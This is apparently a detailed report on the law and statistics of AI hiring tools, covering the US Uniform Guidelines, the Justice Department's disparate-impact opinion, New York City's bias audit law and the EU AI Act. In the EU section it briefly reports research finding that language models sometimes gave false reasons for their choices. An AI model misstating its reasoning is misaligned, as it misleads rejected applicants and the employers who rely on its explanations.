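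Employers have to validate a selection procedure only if it has adverse impact, usually indicated by an impact ratio below four-fifths. They first check the whole hiring process for a job and, if it shows adverse impact, check each component. A balanced final result is not a complete defence. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed Black employees to challenge a test that had screened them out, even though the employer later promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than White ones.

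The Guidelines accept content, criterion and construct evidence, but the three are not interchangeable. An employer cannot rely on content evidence for a test of personality, judgement or leadership, because such a test draws conclusions about traits instead of sampling the work. As part of a validation study, the employer has to look for alternative selection procedures. If two procedures are "substantially equally valid", the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

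Under the Guidelines, larger employers should check for adverse impact in each job at least once a year and keep the records. A validation study requires much more paperwork. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, counts 34 essential items for a criterion study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. The items include a full description of how the employer measured job performance and any statistical correction for range restriction. The Guidelines do not cover age or disability, so they would not settle the age claim against Workday or D.K.'s complaint about captions.

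### Defending a machine-learned score

Suppose an insurer's model passes 30% of Black applicants and 45% of White applicants, a selection-rate ratio of 0.67. The model ranks people on hundreds of résumé features, so the insurer will need evidence of criterion-related validity.

The employer first has to choose a criterion that matters in the job. It can use output, errors, absence or length of service without a full job analysis if it can show that these are important to the business. If it uses supervisors' ratings, it has to make sure that the model's scores do not influence them. The criterion can differ from the label the model was trained to predict. A screener trained to predict who was hired could still pass if its scores also predict performance, but its success in predicting recruiters' decisions would not count as evidence of validity.

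The insurer then has to show a correlation between scores and performance that is statistically significant at the 5% level. The correlation needed depends on the sample size. With 50 agents, it must be at least 0.28, which a tool with a true correlation of 0.30 would reach only a little more than half the time. With a vendor's pooled records on 10,000 agents, 0.02 is enough, even though a tool with a correlation that low is nearly useless. Under the Guidelines, there is no minimum correlation, but enforcement agencies will look closely at a weak correlation from a large sample if the adverse impact is large.

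They also warn against calculating the best statistical weights and testing them on the same people. This matters far more for machine learning than it did for the tests of the 1970s. If the insurer fits an ordinary regression with 20 meaningless features to 50 agents, it should expect the features to account for

20 / (50 − 1) ≈ 41%

of the variation in performance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.64. Among new applicants the correlation would be zero. The Guidelines name two safeguards, a large sample and cross-validation on people who played no part in setting the weights.

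A valid score can still be used in a way that the evidence does not support. If ranking applicants has more adverse impact than a simple pass mark, the insurer has to justify the ranking itself. A pass mark should normally reflect acceptable proficiency in the job, so it is hard to justify one chosen only to leave 60 people to interview.

Machine learning makes it easier for an employer to search for alternatives, since a developer can train dozens of models in an afternoon. Suppose model A has a validity coefficient of 0.30 and an impact ratio of 0.67, while model B has 0.29 and 0.82. If the employer hires the top tenth of applicants, choosing B would lower the average expected performance of hires by less than 0.02 standard deviations. The employer should almost certainly choose B under the Guidelines. If B's coefficient were 0.25, the answer would be less clear, because the Guidelines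 do not define "substantially equally".

### Where machine learning fits badly

The Guidelines assume a test designed for a purpose. A criterion study does not require an explanation of why each question predicts the outcome, so a model that relies on commuting distance could pass if its scores predict how long people stay. An employer could therefore meet the statistical standard without being able to tell a rejected applicant how the score related to the work.

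Models that keep changing are a bigger problem. The Guidelines are written for procedures that stay the same long enough to study. Under the Guidelines, employers should review a study when the job or the labour market changes, but there is no rule for a vendor that retrains its model every month, which is too often for a predictive study of any one version to finish.

An annual check for adverse impact can miss such changes too. Suppose that equal numbers of Black and White people apply throughout the year. Through June, the model passes half of each group. From July, a new version passes 30% of Black applicants and 50% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.60. Over the full year, the pass rates are 40% and 50%, a ratio of 0.80, so the employer has no reason to look further.

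Most employers that buy software would prefer to rely on the vendor's validation. They can if the original study was sound and job analyses show that people in the employer's job and the job studied do substantially the same major tasks. They should also have evidence that the test is fair to the groups in their own labour market, where such evidence exists. A vendor's correlation for "customer service roles" would not be enough without the job analyses. HireVue's correlations with "various job-related outcomes" would also not be enough unless the employer knew what the outcomes were. The Guidelines expressly rule out promotional literature, testimonials and a seller's reputation as substitutes for evidence.

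Borrowing another employer's validation study is harder still when a vendor builds a separate model for each client, as pymetrics did. Even if the games are identical, a style of play that raises an applicant's score at one company can lower it at another, so a study of one client's scores does not validate another's. Employers with similar jobs could instead share one model and study it together, which the Guidelines encourage.

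### What the professional society asks for

The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the American professional body for personnel psychologists, publishes its own standard, *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*. The current edition, from 2018, draws on four decades of research done since the Guidelines. It treats content, criterion and construct evidence as parts of a single argument about what a score means, not as three separate ways to gain approval. It also allows more use of evidence from other employers than the Guidelines do, including meta-analyses, which pool many studies.

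The *Principles* are therefore more lenient about borrowed evidence but stricter about unexplained features. SIOP wants an empirical, logical or theoretical reason for choosing each predictor. Researchers may use a relationship they found by accident, but they should confirm it in a new sample, especially if the first was small. The twenty meaningless features in the insurer's regression would fail that check.

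In 2023, SIOP applied these ideas to software in *Considerations and Recommendations for the Validation and Use of AI-Based Assessments for Employee Selection*. It recommends that scores accurately predict job performance or another relevant outcome, reflect job-related characteristics, stay consistent when the same person is reassessed, and be fair. It also recommends that developers document their decisions so that others can check them.

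Consistency matters even when an employer has a good validity coefficient. Inconsistent scores lower the coefficient, but it is an average over many applicants. A language model whose scores vary between runs may still predict performance fairly well overall while rejecting some people because of an unlucky run.

Psychologists also use a definition of fairness that differs from the four-fifths rule: the same score should predict the same performance in every group. If women who score 70 later earn an average rating of 3.8 and men who score 70 earn 3.5, the tool underestimates women's performance, even if equal shares of both pass. Testing for this requires performance data for each group, and few employers have enough.

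SIOP cannot penalise anyone for ignoring its standards. They matter mainly because employers hire psychologists to validate tests, and both sides in lawsuits call psychologists as expert witnesses. The standards largely leave it to professional judgement to decide how much a model can change before the old evidence stops applying, since no general rule could set that limit.

### How the government withdrew its support

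In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to end the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to stop using the theory in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*.

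This ended a kind of case that individuals can rarely bring on their own. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes a 2021 settlement the EEOC won for women a trucking company had refused to hire as drivers because they failed a test. Many had already done the work successfully elsewhere, and the company had no evidence that the test was related to the job. Burrows chaired the EEOC at the time.

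In February 2026 EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the agency's reading of Title VII was constitutional. On 9 June the Office replied that it was not, and that the Guidelines' validation rules were unlawful. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for federal agencies, then removed the Guidelines from its regulations, effective 31 July. It kept the requirements that selection methods be job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound job analysis. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* describes the practical effect on private employers as limited.

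In July 2026, the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November that would rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). It appears not to have issued the rule by early December. Its last known step was to send the proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. A separate proposal, which still has to go through public comment, would end the duty to keep validation documents and selection records by race, sex and ethnicity.

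The delay probably does not mean the EEOC has changed its mind. It has already withdrawn its guidelines on affirmative action, and on 28 October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records with immediate effect.

### The Justice Department's argument

The Office of Legal Counsel starts from the principle that the government may not pressure employers to discriminate by race. Nearly every hiring requirement affects some groups more than others, so employers who fear lawsuits have a reason to adjust their decisions to balance outcomes across groups. The Office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done better. The Office concludes that disparate-impact liability is constitutional only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination.

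Three requirements follow from this, each of which would move work from employers to the people suing them.

| Issue | Uniform Guidelines | Justice Department opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Is the procedure related to the job? | The employer shows this with a validation study | Courts presume it, unless the procedure has no plausible link to the job |
| What caused the disparity? | The employer examines each component once the whole process shows adverse impact | The plaintiff identifies the practice and proves that it caused the disparity |
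| Is there a less harmful alternative? | The employer looks for one during validation | The plaintiff proves that one exists and is equally effective, including on cost |

On 1 July a group of former EEOC leaders, including former chairs Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They object that the idea of disparate impact as a mere detection tool comes from Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined. The Office also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision about electoral districts drawn on the basis of race, but the former leaders consider it too different from neutral hiring tests to be relevant. They add that since 1964 Title VII has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, even without a discriminatory motive.

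They also say the Office gives no evidence that employers feel pressure to make decisions based on race. *Ricci* is some evidence of that pressure, but the city lost the case. The Court held that an employer needs strong evidence that it would be liable before it throws out test results, so Title VII already limits the race-based decisions that worry the Office.

pymetrics may be a better example of the pressure. It rejected models that failed the four-fifths test and looked for others, so racial outcomes directly influenced which model a client received. On the Office's reasoning, even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, and this could make the search for a less harmful model legally risky. The opinion does not discuss such software. There is a good counterargument in *Ricci* itself, where the majority said that employers may consider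 how to design a test to give everyone a fair opportunity before they administer it. A developer who compares models before anybody applies changes no applicant's result afterwards.

#### Presumed job-related

Title VII requires an employer to show that a practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Under the Office's interpretation of "necessity", a practice need only be a reasonable or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. The Office takes much of this interpretation from a Supreme Court decision on housing discrimination, but the housing law lacks the sentence on business necessity that Congress added to Title VII in 1991. The former leaders argue that a presumption in the employer's favour contradicts that sentence and would encourage employers to use AI tools they have not validated.

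The Office's complaint about cost is reasonable. A small employer probably cannot produce 34 items of documentation, and an employer worried about litigation may not try a better method. But a plausible link to the job is a very low standard for software. Amazon's ranker scored résumés on terms that past candidates had used, which sounds relevant to hiring, yet its results were reportedly almost random. Under the opinion, a plaintiff would have to show that such a tool was arbitrary, usually without access to the data that could prove it.

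#### Stricter proof of causation

The Supreme Court had already set out the requirement to identify a specific practice in *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), and Congress kept it in 1991. The Office wants courts to enforce it from the first filing, so that employers do not have to defend disparities they did not create. Applicants screened by software would struggle to meet the requirement, because they often cannot tell which features an employer switched on.

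Under an exception in Title VII, a court may treat a whole decision process as one practice if the plaintiff shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. A model that combines hundreds of interacting features is likely to qualify, so a plaintiff might not have to identify the feature responsible for the disparate impact. The Office does not discuss this exception.

#### An equally effective alternative

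Title VII already puts the burden of proving an alternative on the plaintiff. The Office would make that burden heavier by holding that an employer may keep its method whenever the cost or effectiveness of the alternative is reasonably debatable. With records on 500 agents, for example, the insurer probably could not tell whether model A or model B predicts better. Under the Guidelines, that uncertainty is a reason to choose B, which has less adverse impact, but under the Office's opinion it would let the insurer keep A.

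Part of the dispute is about which precedents apply. The Office quotes *Wards Cove* for the rule that an alternative must be equally effective, with cost taken into account. In 1991 Congress directed courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before that decision. But the language about cost comes from a 1988 opinion that four justices had joined, so the Office can argue that the law already allowed courts to consider cost.

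### What private employers still face

The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It cannot amend Title VII or overrule the Supreme Court, and applicants can still sue. Judges may find its reasoning persuasive, and Crowell & Moring expect employers to use it to challenge disparate-impact liability. The Office expressly excluded age discrimination from its analysis, so the opinion does not directly help Workday against the 15,000 people in the age collective.

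Rescinding the Guidelines would leave employers with the same burden of proof but without an official method for meeting it. National Law Review notes that courts have long accepted the Guidelines' approach and may continue to find it persuasive. The EEOC's plan also leaves other agencies free to apply the Guidelines. An employer that validates its software to SIOP's standards would therefore still have a recognised basis for its defence. One that stops validating would have to persuade a judge to accept the Justice Department's presumption.

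State law is moving in the other direction. HR Dive reports that the Illinois legislature has approved a bill banning disparate-impact discrimination. New Jersey has rules on disparate impact, and DCI Consulting (2026) has published a guide to them. In California, the *Mobley* plaintiffs are already using state law against a vendor. An employer that hires across the country would struggle to validate its software for only some states.

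The loss of federal enforcement may protect employers more than the opinion does. The EEOC can investigate an employer and demand its records, while private plaintiffs have to find a lawyer and fight for the data, as the Workday case shows. If the EEOC also ends the recordkeeping requirement, some employers will stop collecting the data on race and sex that would reveal a disparity. That would be risky, because a plaintiff may still find the disparity by other means, and by then the employer may have discarded the validation records it needs to defend itself.

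## New York City's bias audit law

New York City requires some private employers to publish figures on the race and sex of the people they select, though the federal government may soon let private employers stop recording this information. The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study of how employers responded.

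### The tools and employers it covers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), applies it to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to assess people for hiring or promotion, if the job is based at least part of the time at an office in the city. Screening counts, so the law can cover a tool that only decides which résumés a recruiter reads. But it protects only people who have applied for a specific position, so Workday's Fetch, which searches past applicants for people who might suit a new opening, would apparently fall outside it.

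The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, a phrase that DCWP's rules define narrowly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. Suppose the insurer ranks applicants by combining a model's score with a recruiter's rating. The law applies if the score has 51% of the weight but not if each has 50%, even though almost the same people would get interviews.

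An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must list the qualifications or characteristics that the tool will assess and explain how to request an accommodation. D.K.'s invitation to a HireVue interview reportedly did not explain how to request one. Applicants can also ask in writing what data the tool collects and where the data come from. The employer has 30 days to answer, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. But an employer does not have to offer another form of assessment unless another law requires it.

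These duties fall on the employer, not the vendor, even when the vendor built the tool, though a vendor may commission an audit for its customers to use. The auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop the tool. DCWP does not approve or license auditors. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

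### What the auditor calculates

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the 14 combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal a gap that the separate figures hide. Suppose that 100 people from each of four groups apply:

| People who pass | White | Black | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
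| Men | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Women | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 85 of 200 |
| Both | 100 of 200 | 85 of 200 | 185 of 400 |

The impact ratio is 0.85 for both women and Black applicants, which is above the four-fifths threshold, but for Black women it is 35/50, or 0.70, which is below it. The 2020 audit of pymetrics did not test such combinations, so the law is stricter in this respect.

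Many tools give a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor finds the median score of everyone in the sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. This share, called the scoring rate, replaces the selection rate in the impact ratio.

Few employers with hundreds of applicants use the median score as their cut-off. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 540 men and 460 women score above the median, so the ratio of women to men is 0.85. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, the top 200 applicants will include about 117 men and 83 women, a ratio of 0.71. An employer that interviews only those 200 could publish the 0.85 ratio and comply with the law.

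### What it leaves out

The bias audit does not cover validity, so an employer can publish excellent impact ratios for a tool that predicts nothing. A lottery, for example, would do very well in the audit because it would give every group about the same chance of selection.

Like the Uniform Guidelines, the required audit leaves out age and disability. The definition in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) sets only a minimum, so auditors may test for more. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, and nearly all of the 116 covered only the required groups. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to examine the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

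An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The audits that Wright and colleagues read omitted a fifth of the impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. A statistical reason for the exception is that a small group's ratio can be low by chance. If a group of 20 applicants has the same 50% chance of passing as everyone else, its ratio will still be below 0.8 about 13% of the time. But the law does not require a significance test for the groups that remain.

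A larger gap is that an employer may rely on an audit that pools data from many of a vendor's customers, provided the employer contributed some data or is using the tool for the first time. The customers do not have to be hiring for the same kind of job. As the pymetrics data showed, pooled figures can hide adverse impact at individual positions. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each posted audits of HireVue tools, and Gerchick and colleagues think these probably included results from the same underlying analyses. Someone applying to JetBlue cannot tell from such an audit how JetBlue's own applicants fared.

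The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an unfavourable audit result has no direct consequence. An employer whose tool falls below 0.8 can keep using it, subject to the ordinary discrimination laws.

### A search of 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits and notices as a job applicant might. Wright and colleagues gave them a random sample of 391 employers, drawn mainly from those that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

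The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. They often gave up after clicking through almost 20 pages, and many documents that looked like bias audits were pay audits or diversity reports.

These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer might have no covered tool, might have decided that its tool did not "substantially assist" its decisions, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have sent its notices by email, which the students could not see because they did not submit applications. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Outsiders could not check this, because it depends on how much weight each company's recruiters give a score.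 Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can count only the employers that comply.

Some employers probably did hide audits. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed its audit from the web before the students began, and an archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. A lawyer might well advise withholding such an audit, because a published ratio below 0.8 can help an applicant sue for discrimination, and a suit could cost far more than the city's fines. The federal retreat from disparate-impact enforcement removes only part of this risk.

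### What the published audits show

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the 116 audits. These low ratios appeared only in comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group had less than four fifths of the White rate. The remaining sets showed no clear pattern.

This looks very different from the earlier study, in which only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Much of the difference comes from counting audits instead of ratios. If 2.3% of ratios were low and scattered at random, about 38% of audits with 20 ratios would contain at least one low ratio. Chance will also produce some low ratios, especially in small groups. Low ratios by race are therefore common enough to deserve investigation, but the audits cannot show how many of the tools would have adverse impact at a particular employer.

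Missing data make the favourable results less reassuring too. Applicants do not have to state their race or sex, and the city does not let auditors infer it. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' details were missing, and in several the missing applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If everyone whose race is unknown belonged to one group, that group's true selection rate would lie between

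selected / (applied + unknown) and (selected + unknown) / (applied + unknown).

If a tool selects 45 of 100 Black applicants and half of White applicants, the published ratio of their selection rates is 0.90. If another 50 applicants did not state their race, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.60, if all 50 were Black and rejected, to 1.27, if all 50 were Black and selected. In the audits that gave enough information, 70% of ratios could be below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group being assessed and were rejected, which the researchers acknowledge is an extreme assumption. When they instead spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, but still assumed that the tool rejected all of those in the group being assessed, the share fell to 28%.

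Some audits contain almost no information about real hiring. If an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor may use test data, and DCWP has set no requirements for that data. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in 16% of audit reports. In some cases the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator.

Applicants would struggle to use even the better audits. More than half of these audits did not identify the job, and 86% omitted the date when the employer began using the tool, although the law requires that date. Without version numbers, nobody can tell whether results changed between two years because of different applicants or a new model.

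### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In June 2025 the commissioner of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) told the City Council that the agency was not a specialist in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The agency took what Mayuga called an "education-first approach" and had not received many complaints.

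In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a report on DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged the system ineffective, according to DLA Piper. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints process by calling 311, the city's information line, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

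A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. Applicants also have little reason to complain about a missing audit if nobody has told them that software is assessing them.

DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff then reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. None of the 17 has been proved, and one company may account for several. All 32 companies came from published lists of employers that had posted audits, so the review could not detect an employer that used a covered tool and posted nothing, which is a more serious breach and probably a more common one.

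DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, review audits more thoroughly, monitor the yearly deadline and consult the technology office. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why complaints were so rare, look for unreported breaches, or investigate all 17 potential violations. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave DCWP no power to look for breaches itself, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP could do so.

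### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP has since become generally more aggressive. Sam Levine, former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over as commissioner early in 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave the agency more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. In the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

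It is unclear whether this has led to any penalties under Local Law 144. The rules that WilmerHale describes as pending concern hidden fees and chatbots, not bias audits. In August 2026, DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still gave July 2023 as the future start date for enforcement, though it also listed the breaches that people could report.

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires the city's technology department to study how algorithmic tools affect municipal employees, including how the city hires them. The study does not cover applicants to private companies, so it will not settle whether the bias audit law works either. The department must report within three months of finishing the study but has no deadline for finishing it.

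### Has the law failed?

Local Law 144 was supposed to let applicants avoid biased tools and give employers a reason to choose fairer ones. There is little sign that it has helped applicants avoid biased tools. Most will never find an audit, and those who do cannot compare the tool with human recruiters, because no law requires comparable figures for human decisions. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Of the 25 audit reports they found from 2023, only 13 had a 2024 successor they could find, although an audit expires after a year.

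The second effect is harder to rule out. Columbia News Service reported in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) that some employers gave up their tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. Wright and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the law, think it is most likely to help by making employers measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. But an employer that drops a tool has to assess applicants some other way, which may lead to more or less discrimination.

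The law's defenders can also point out that before 2023, nondisclosure agreements covered nearly all bias audits. The law created a market in which at least 11 firms have audited tools from 22 vendors, and anyone can now download the results as a single dataset. The weaknesses of these audits are visible largely because the law made employers publish them, though so far publication has helped researchers much more than applicants.

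Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York City's but requires notices but not audits, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026) in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*. Courts there may consider an employer's bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers an incentive, absent from New York's law, to test for bias, but the public may never see the results.

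The researchers would rather improve the audits. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit audits to the city in a standard format that includes the tool's version number, and want the city to publish them all on one website. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result. Employers could then no longer avoid an audit by lowering a score's weight from 51% to 50%, and a missing audit would be much stronger evidence that an employer had broken the law.

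## The EU AI Act and Colorado's replacement law

New York City's law makes employers publish an audit, but it doesn't regulate how vendors build their tools or how employers treat the people they reject. The European Union's AI Act focuses on the tools, and gives vendors and employers duties before and during their use. Colorado's law, which legislators rewrote in 2026, is mainly about giving applicants a notice, an explanation and a chance to have a person review the decision. The EU's ban on reading emotions already applies to hiring, but its duties for hiring tools don't start until 2 December 2027. Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though a court order has put enforcement on hold.

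### Why hiring tools count as high-risk

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their purpose. It bans a few uses, imposes heavy obligations on those it classifies as high-risk, and places few or no obligations on most others. The high-risk uses include recruitment, in particular targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. According to the preamble, such systems can affect people's careers and livelihoods and can perpetuate past discrimination, for example against women, older people and disabled people.

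A tool on the list is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk because it does only a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, checks past decisions for unusual patterns, or prepares material for a later assessment. But these exceptions never cover a tool that profiles people, as a résumé ranker does. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's performance at work, so a program that converts résumés to a single format probably does not count as profiling.

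Vendors decide for themselves whether an exception applies. They must still write down their reasons before they sell the tool, and they must register it in an EU database, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

Since February 2025 the Act has also banned software that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as faces and voices, so an employer may not use software that rates an applicant's enthusiasm from tone of voice. Software that scores only a transcript is legal, though the Act classes it as high-risk.

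### The vendor's duties

The Act gives the vendor of a high-risk tool six main duties.

| Duty | What it means for a résumé ranker |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Work out how the ranker could harm applicants, reduce those risks, and repeat the exercise throughout the product's life |
| Data quality | Train and test on data that represent the people the ranker will score, and examine the data for bias |
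| Documentation | Describe the design, testing and limits for the authorities, and write instructions for employers |
| Logging | Build the ranker so that it automatically records its own operation |
| Human oversight | Let a person interpret, override or stop the ranker, and guard against over-reliance on it |
| Accuracy | Reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions |

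The data duty is the most relevant to the problems Amazon and MultiCo ran into. A vendor must record its assumptions about what its data measure and identify any gaps that matter. If it trained the ranker on who was hired, it would have to explain why being hired is a reasonable stand-in for being good at the job. It would probably also have to acknowledge that it has no outcome data for rejected applicants.

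The accuracy duty is weaker because the Act does not specify what a hiring tool should predict. A vendor could truthfully report that its ranker reproduces 90% of recruiters' decisions, but that figure would not satisfy the Uniform Guidelines.

Vendors of hiring tools also check their own compliance, whereas New York City requires an independent auditor. A vendor that fails to meet these duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are lower for small companies.

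### The employer's duties

An employer that uses a high-risk system has to follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to trained people with real authority. It has to monitor the system, tell the vendor about serious problems, and keep the logs for at least six months. It must tell workers and their representatives before using the system on them, and tell applicants that the system is helping to make decisions about them.

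Six months is too short for a predictive study, so an employer that keeps its logs only for the minimum period could delete the scores before it knows how its new hires perform.

An employer can also take on the vendor's duties by accident. If it ranks applicants with a general chatbot that wasn't designed for hiring, it has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one, and the Act treats the employer as the provider. HR staff who paste résumés into a chatbot are unlikely to know this.

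Rejected applicants have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision is based on the system's output, affects them significantly and, in their view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer cannot safely meet this duty by forwarding a language model's own justification, because Castleman and colleagues found that models sometimes gave false reasons for their choices.

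### Why the EU postponed the duties

The duties for hiring tools were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027. Its preamble attributes the change to late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory bodies, which together made compliance more burdensome than expected.

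The Act is written in general terms, and the standards are supposed to turn phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into procedures. The authorities will presume that a vendor that follows the standards complies with the Act. The Commission had proposed to start the duties only once it had confirmed that the standards were available. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Parliament and the national governments insisted on a fixed date instead. The duties will therefore begin in December 2027 even if the standards are late again, in which case vendors would have to work out for themselves how accurate a résumé ranker has to be.

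It is less clear whether the amendment postpones the right to an explanation. Cuatrecasas lists only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter as delayed, and this right is in a later chapter. But applicants have the right only if the tool is classed as high-risk, and the classification rules are among those delayed, so they probably cannot use it against a hiring tool before December 2027.

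Tools already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. This could reward a vendor for keeping an old ranker unchanged, even if a newer one would be fairer. It is also unclear how the exemption applies to a product built on another company's language model. Replacing the model can change which applicants pass, as the tests of successive GPT versions showed, but a vendor might argue that its own product's design has not changed.

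### Testing for bias without data on protected groups

Calculating an impact ratio requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. European data protection law heavily restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. This made it much harder for employers to test for bias by ethnicity or disability than by sex or age, which are not special categories and could already be used for testing under the ordinary rules.

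The original AI Act made an exception that let vendors of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Employers could not use this exception to check a purchased ranker on their own applicants, although a tool that passes the vendor's tests can still have adverse impact at one employer, as pymetrics' did. According to the amendment's preamble, employers' own actions can also cause bias. The amendment's new Article 4a extends the exception to employers and to makers and users of lower-risk AI. The article applies before the high-risk duties begin, so vendors can use it to prepare for them.

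The processing must be "strictly necessary", and it is allowed only if synthetic or anonymised data would not serve the purpose. The safeguards listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) are pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), access controls, limits on passing the data on, and timely deletion. The Commission had wanted to require only that the processing be "necessary", but Parliament and the national governments kept the higher threshold. National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies had also recommended keeping it.

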